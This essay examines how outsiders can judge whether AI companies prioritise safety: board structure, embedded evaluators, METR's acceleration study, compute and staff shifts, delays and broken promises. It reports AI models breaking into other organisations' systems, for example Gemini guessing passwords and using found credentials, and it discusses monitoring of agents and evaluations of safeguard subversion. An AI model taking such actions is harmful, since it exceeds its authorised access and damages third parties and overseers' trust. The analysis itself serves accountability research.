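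The prospectus also doesn't make clear who decides whether to release a model. Frazier found no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy left the final judgement to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is currently Sam McCandlish, another of the seven founders.

A further weakness is that the board's safety and risk committee presumably depends on staff to tell it what a worrying result means, because neither of its two members is an AI researcher. They are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and both have run large organisations. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The company has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating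 committee, so an executive helps choose some of the people who oversee executives.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, so a hostile investor could replace only about a third of the board at a time. If the wrong people ever gained control of the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but those provisions would lose the added protection of an independent trust choosing directors.

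### Founder control at Meta, and a division at Google

Meta has no equivalent of the trust. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, holds a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so other shareholders cannot outvote him. According to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta resisted activist shareholders over children's safety for years before it agreed, in August 2026, to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

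Zuckerberg has the authority to stop a model, gets information directly from his staff and would almost certainly keep his job afterwards. When Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, nobody could have reversed that decision without his consent. But if he wanted to release a model that frightened his researchers, no director could stop him for long. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, not about models.

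The people at Google who first worried about dangerous AI run one of its divisions but don't control the company. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind and answers to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

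DeepMind has an internal review committee that oversees its human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Schuett and colleagues cite the committee as a working example of an ethics board. Google set up an outside council in 2019, but a dispute over its members ended it after a week. After ChatGPT appeared, Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, a decision that belonged to the parent company rather than a research division.

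Alphabet earns so much from advertising that it could afford to delay an AI model more easily than Anthropic, which has to pay for its chips mainly by selling Claude. Pichai and the founders would decide whether to do so.

An advisory board without authority can sometimes put pressure on a company by resigning. In 2022 nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced a Taser-equipped drone for schools without consulting them. Axon paused the project at about the same time. But members can resign only once, and the company can replace them with more agreeable people, so the threat works best while the board is well known and its members are hard to replace.

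### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

Directors could rely less on management if somebody independent told them what was happening inside the company. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposed in September 2026, might do this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will observe models during training, follow the decisions that govern them and speak to employees. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

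The announced terms give evaluators no power to stop a model. Evaluators can warn staff and, subject to redactions, the public. They have influence only if executives, directors or a regulator act on their warnings. Boards would be the natural users of the evaluators' findings, but the companies have mostly described evaluators as a way to inform the public.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will put six people in the company for four months to assess, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can redact confidential information but cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish claims based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish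 them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to a claim, Apollo can say so.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could learn less than before, even if they work inside OpenAI.

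Accenture's independence is open to question for a different reason. Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. The two also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

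A fully independent evaluator could still be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get test results that are informative outside the settings of the test. A company's own teams may also check less thoroughly once they think somebody else is checking. Schuett and colleagues raise this worry about ethics boards, and it applies to independent evaluators too.

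### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

The best example of what deep access can produce is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study began before Amodei's proposal, and Anthropic treats it as a separate project. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and analysed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

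On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

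METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would soon stop the acceleration.

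Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited a company that was about to sell shares.

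METR had also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Publicly, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Readers of the public version would have had a more reassuring picture than Anthropic's own staff had.

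METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had made the more basic criticism that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion. As both cases show, METR can contradict Anthropic in public.

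It cannot make Anthropic act. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis and new safety measures. The company's remaining promises to delay a model depend on how its rivals are doing, which Anthropic itself judges.

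## How to tell a real priority from a stated one

METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot make it act, so outsiders have to judge how much the company cares about safety from what it says and does. Chief executives' statements are not much help, because an executive who cared only about profit would probably make them too. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. That same month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

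Companies also say and do things that seem to conflict. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against continuing to scale at full speed. The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). Pachocki may still be sincere, since someone can want everyone to slow down and still keep up until they do, but an insincere company would behave the same way.

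### Two kinds of decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt rules and departments because outsiders expect them, but carry on working much as before. They called this gap between formal structure and daily work decoupling. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policy–practice decoupling, where an organisation does not follow its own rules, from means–ends decoupling, where it follows them but they do not achieve their purpose.

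OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is an example of policy–practice decoupling, if sources were right that the team never got it. Anthropic's audits of its models before the summer of 2026 are closer to means–ends decoupling. The company carried out the audits, but they did not reveal how badly the models might behave, and the models later broke into three organisations.

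Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling, in which organizations follow policies that may do little to achieve their goals, to spread as outsiders checked compliance more closely. This is a danger for AI companies because an evaluator can easily confirm that a company ran every test in its policy, but may find it much harder to tell whether a model that passed them is safe.

### Why costly actions are better evidence

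A company gives better evidence that safety is a real priority by visibly giving up revenue, speed, computing power or control for it than by making a statement. A company that doesn't care about safety is less likely to make such a sacrifice.

Suppose that half of all AI companies sincerely put safety first and the other half only claim to. If 95 per cent of the sincere companies publish a safety policy, and 90 per cent of the others do too, a company with a policy has a 51 per cent chance of being sincere, barely more than the 50 per cent we started with. Now suppose that 40 per cent of the sincere companies would delay a valuable model for safety, but only 5 per cent of the others would. A company that delays its model then has an 89 per cent chance of being sincere.

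An action that looks like a sacrifice for safety can still mislead. The company may give up little, as when it delays a training run for which its chips have not arrived. Or it may have wanted to do the same thing for another reason, such as protecting its trade secrets. If 30 per cent of the insincere companies would delay for reasons like these, there is only a 57 per cent chance that a company that delays is sincere.

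A costly action also shows nothing about means–ends decoupling, because a company can spend a fortune on a safeguard that does not work.

### Published policies and outside grades

Almost every leading developer now has a safety policy, so having one is little evidence that safety is a real priority. The policy's contents might be better evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

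The companies scored particularly badly on independent oversight. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most policies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development. Such vague wording makes policy–practice decoupling hard to detect, because outsiders have no definite rule to compare with the company's conduct.

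The scores also have the opposite problem, because a company that makes precise promises and breaks them could outscore one that promises little and does more. The researchers acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, that documents may not reflect practice, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score is for a policy the company has since replaced with version 3.0.

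The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than companies' policies. A panel of independent experts grades each company on more than 30 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) each received a D. No company scored above a D on "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling AI much more capable than people. The five Western companies have since published or updated fuller frameworks, so the December grades are partly out of date.

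Some companies have objected to such grades. When the institute and SaferAI both published ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that its approach to safety "extends well beyond what's captured". When Reuters asked xAI about the December edition, Reuters received what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Google DeepMind's objection is reasonable, because graders mostly have to rely on what companies disclose, and a careful but secretive company will score badly. But Google could reduce this problem by disclosing more.

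Both sets of grades help find gaps in what companies have promised, but they don't show what a company would give up for safety when it has a profitable model to sell.

### Computing power

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told *MIT Technology Review* in September that the company had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training towards safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The figure describes a change in allocation, which seems large for a company short of chips. Outsiders cannot tell how much computing OpenAI now devotes to safety without knowing what share safety had before, what counts as safety work and how long the shift will last.

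Monitoring might account for most of the shift. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Suppose OpenAI had a million chips and ran monitored models on 300,000 of them. Monitoring would need about 60,000 more, or 6 per cent of the total. That would fall within Chen's range even if OpenAI added no chips for alignment research. Monitoring is real safety work, but OpenAI also needs it to stop its agents from breaking into its own systems again.

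Chen gave the interview while OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, so the company may have given up less by lending other work the chips it could not use for training. But he may have been describing an earlier and more lasting shift.

An earlier dispute shows how hard such claims are to settle. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) explains that OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said in February that researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. Chen replied that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's computing power. Both accounts could be true if most of that research concerned language models, but outsiders could not check the allocations.

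We also cannot rank OpenAI against Anthropic, which has said that safety used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power in one week. Anthropic reported a level and OpenAI reported a change, and the two figures are shares of different totals. Both companies could make their figures far more useful by reporting the same measure every quarter and letting an auditor check it.

### Reassigned staff

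On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved "dozens" of technical employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving "over 100 more", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models. The second group includes some senior technical team leaders.

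A hundred people are slightly less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but that figure probably understates the effect of losing them, because they make the models more capable and a company cannot quickly replace them. If the three teams had 1,000 members between them, losing 100 would slow their work noticeably.

Anthropic also had other reasons to move them. Some of the work protects its models and research secrets from theft, which any company would want. *AI #192*, by thezvi, recounts how friendly hackers testing Anthropic's defences in the autumn got into its internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. Anthropic is now replacing outside software with its own. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, a number that could reflect unusual diligence, poor security beforehand or better tools for finding flaws.

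Outsiders can confirm some of these moves from job titles and publications, but they cannot tell whether the new jobs are permanent or whether Anthropic has hired replacements for the old ones. The line between safety and ordinary product work is also unclear. An engineer who repairs a training environment so that a model cannot cheat makes the model both safer and better at its job.

Departing staff are another source of evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned in October. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the underlying problem is their culture. His complaint deserves more weight than most because outsiders depend heavily on reports like his. But it is still one person's judgement, and accounts from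 people who resign are likely to overrepresent critics, since satisfied staff have less reason to leave.

### Delays

Anthropic delayed a model for safety before the breaches of 2026. In February 2025, its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei told them to take the time they needed, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

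Amodei called the decision "painful", but the delay was only a week. Anthropic gave up much more in 2026 by holding Mythos back from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as writing that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The motive is still hard to isolate, because a company short of chips may have trouble supplying a large new model to everyone who wants it.

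On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. He said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, it would be giving up half its lead.

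Anthropic might be giving up much less than the delay in pretraining suggests. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't necessarily know when training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research and development has continued. Anthropic can also use the chips it would have used for pretraining to serve customers.

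The best evidence that the delay is real comes from Anthropic's prospectus. As Tech Trenches points out, the company told investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights. This was probably the same delay. If so, Anthropic decided on it before going public and before employees' doubts about unreleased models reached the press in late November. A false statement in a prospectus can also lead to expensive lawsuits, so the company is unlikely to have invented the delay altogether.

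Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not show that investors thought the delay cost nothing, because funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei as saying that the company had accepted "costly delays". Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse. Anthropic still had new products to sell, because it had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Customers would be able to see whether the hold lasted, but not which models Anthropic would otherwise have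 released.

OpenAI's delays in 2026 were also hard to verify. When it announced its two-week pause in August, it did not answer questions about when the pause had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Outsiders can estimate the dates from the company's later statements, but they can't tell what OpenAI would have trained in those two weeks.

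### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use it for security and safety research once they judge it safe to run internally. Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, giving human researchers time to study each new model before it helps build the next.

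The wait probably slows Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can still use the previous model. If the new one would let them work 20 per cent faster, two weeks without it would set them back less than three days. They would need some of that time to test the new model anyway. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

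Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic obeys the rule, because the company decides which research counts as safety work. Suppose researchers use the new model to find a better way of detecting mistakes in code. They could describe this as work on monitoring, then use the results to train a model to write better code. An embedded evaluator could look through records of how staff used the model, but would still have to decide what the research was for.

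The wait is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the training delay, but it may still be useful as a trial. If Anthropic works out how to separate safety research from capabilities research, a regulator could copy the method and apply a longer wait to everyone.

### Is it enough?

A safety measure can require a real sacrifice and still be far too small for the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but considers six weeks almost nothing. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

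A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why Amodei might sincerely believe his own warnings and still do no more about them. Suppose he thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic leads and 60 per cent if a less careful company does. If he also thinks that stopping would hand the lead to that company, continuing is the better bet, even though a 20 per cent chance of disaster is appalling.

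This defence depends on estimates that favour Anthropic, and nobody can check those either. But it means that the size of a sacrifice alone is a poor measure of sincerity, because Lifland and Amodei could be equally worried about AI and still disagree about whether a pause would work.

### Promises that became expensive

A safety promise becomes informative when keeping it requires a sacrifice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, or ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Higher levels require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not defined ASL-4 as promised.

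An Anthropic spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy did not include the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had also originally promised to define. Anthropic did not flag this change in the policy's main version history, though it discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

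Anthropic broke this promise, but it wasn't the most important one in the policy. The company applied the stronger ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them, which was the main point of having levels. It later dropped its pledge to pause, which might have cost far more to keep, but it kept its limits on military use and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair.

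OpenAI's record is mixed too. It restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities after rating Astra Critical, as its framework required. Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but the agreements that followed in November were narrower. thezvi notes that OpenAI described these agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a promise, especially one made before they understood the technology. A revision is more suspicious if it comes just as the promise starts to constrain the company, allows something profitable, and has no clear explanation. SaferAI researchers found that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is backsliding or learning without a record of changes and the reasons for them.

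xAI missed a much easier deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that it would produce a revised version within three months, but did so only in August. Writing a document costs very little compared with withholding a model. A company that misses such a deadline gives outsiders little reason to expect it to keep a harder promise.

### Six companies compared

The table applies these indicators to five Western companies and Zhipu AI. The grades come from the December 2025 AI Safety Index, and "none known" means only that no public report has been found.

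| Company | Grade | Staff or computing power moved to safety | Delay accepted for safety | Promises that were tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Dozens of staff, with over 100 more moving | Mythos, about four months; next training run, at least six weeks | Kept its limits on military use; dropped its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | 5–10% of computing power | Several pauses in 2026; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Restricted Astra; reportedly withheld computing power from Superalignment |
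| Google DeepMind | C | None known | None known in 2026 | Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons |
| Meta | D | None known | Muse delayed | Published its framework on time; no costly test known |
| xAI | D | None known | None known | Revised its framework about three months late |
| Zhipu AI | D | None known | None known | Signed the Seoul commitments, but METR listed no framework |

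Anthropic and OpenAI show the most evidence of making sacrifices for safety, but also the most evidence of breaking promises. They make more commitments and attract more journalists, so outsiders have more chances to find broken promises. The blanks for Zhipu AI may partly reflect how little Western reporters and researchers write about Chinese developers. I am therefore fairly confident that safety has changed major decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, but much less confident about how the other four companies rank.

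### Why similar accidents led to different responses

Four of the companies in the table had broadly similar accidents in 2026. Besides the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, according to KTVU, by guessing passwords at one and using credentials it found in a public repository at the other two. Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after an outside firm's testing mistake gave the model internet access.

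OpenAI paused training of its latest models afterwards. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause in August, but it had stopped its cyber evaluations and also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its later delay in pretraining does not count as a response, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have halted any work because of its accident, although Meta delayed Muse over safety and security concerns. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after its predecessor, though thezvi complained that nobody could use it yet.

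The seriousness of the accidents explains only part of this. OpenAI's was the worst and led to the longest known halt, but Anthropic's and Google's accidents were very similar, and each affected three organisations.

The companies also face many of the same laws, but these can require more of some companies than others. Under California's SB 53, a company with a precise safety framework has more to comply with than one with a vague framework. The SaferAI study notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

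Google and Meta earn enough from advertising to survive a long pause in AI development, while Anthropic needs sales of Claude to pay for its chips. If the ability to afford a pause were decisive, we would expect Google and Meta to have paused first. Their position in the race may matter more, since a company already behind has no lead to give up and may fear falling further back.

Reputation probably explains some of the difference. Anthropic recruits researchers and wins customers partly by presenting itself as the careful company, so it would lose more than Meta if people learned it had ignored a breach. Its employees were also about five times as likely as Google DeepMind's to sign the July letter on pacing AI development. Even an Anthropic manager who cared only about the business would have had good reason to stop the tests.

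With only four companies, we cannot separate the effect of reputation from that of sincere concern, which also seems stronger at Anthropic. We also may not know how large the difference between the companies is. Google did not disclose the breaches until a newspaper asked, so it might also have halted its own tests in May without telling anyone.
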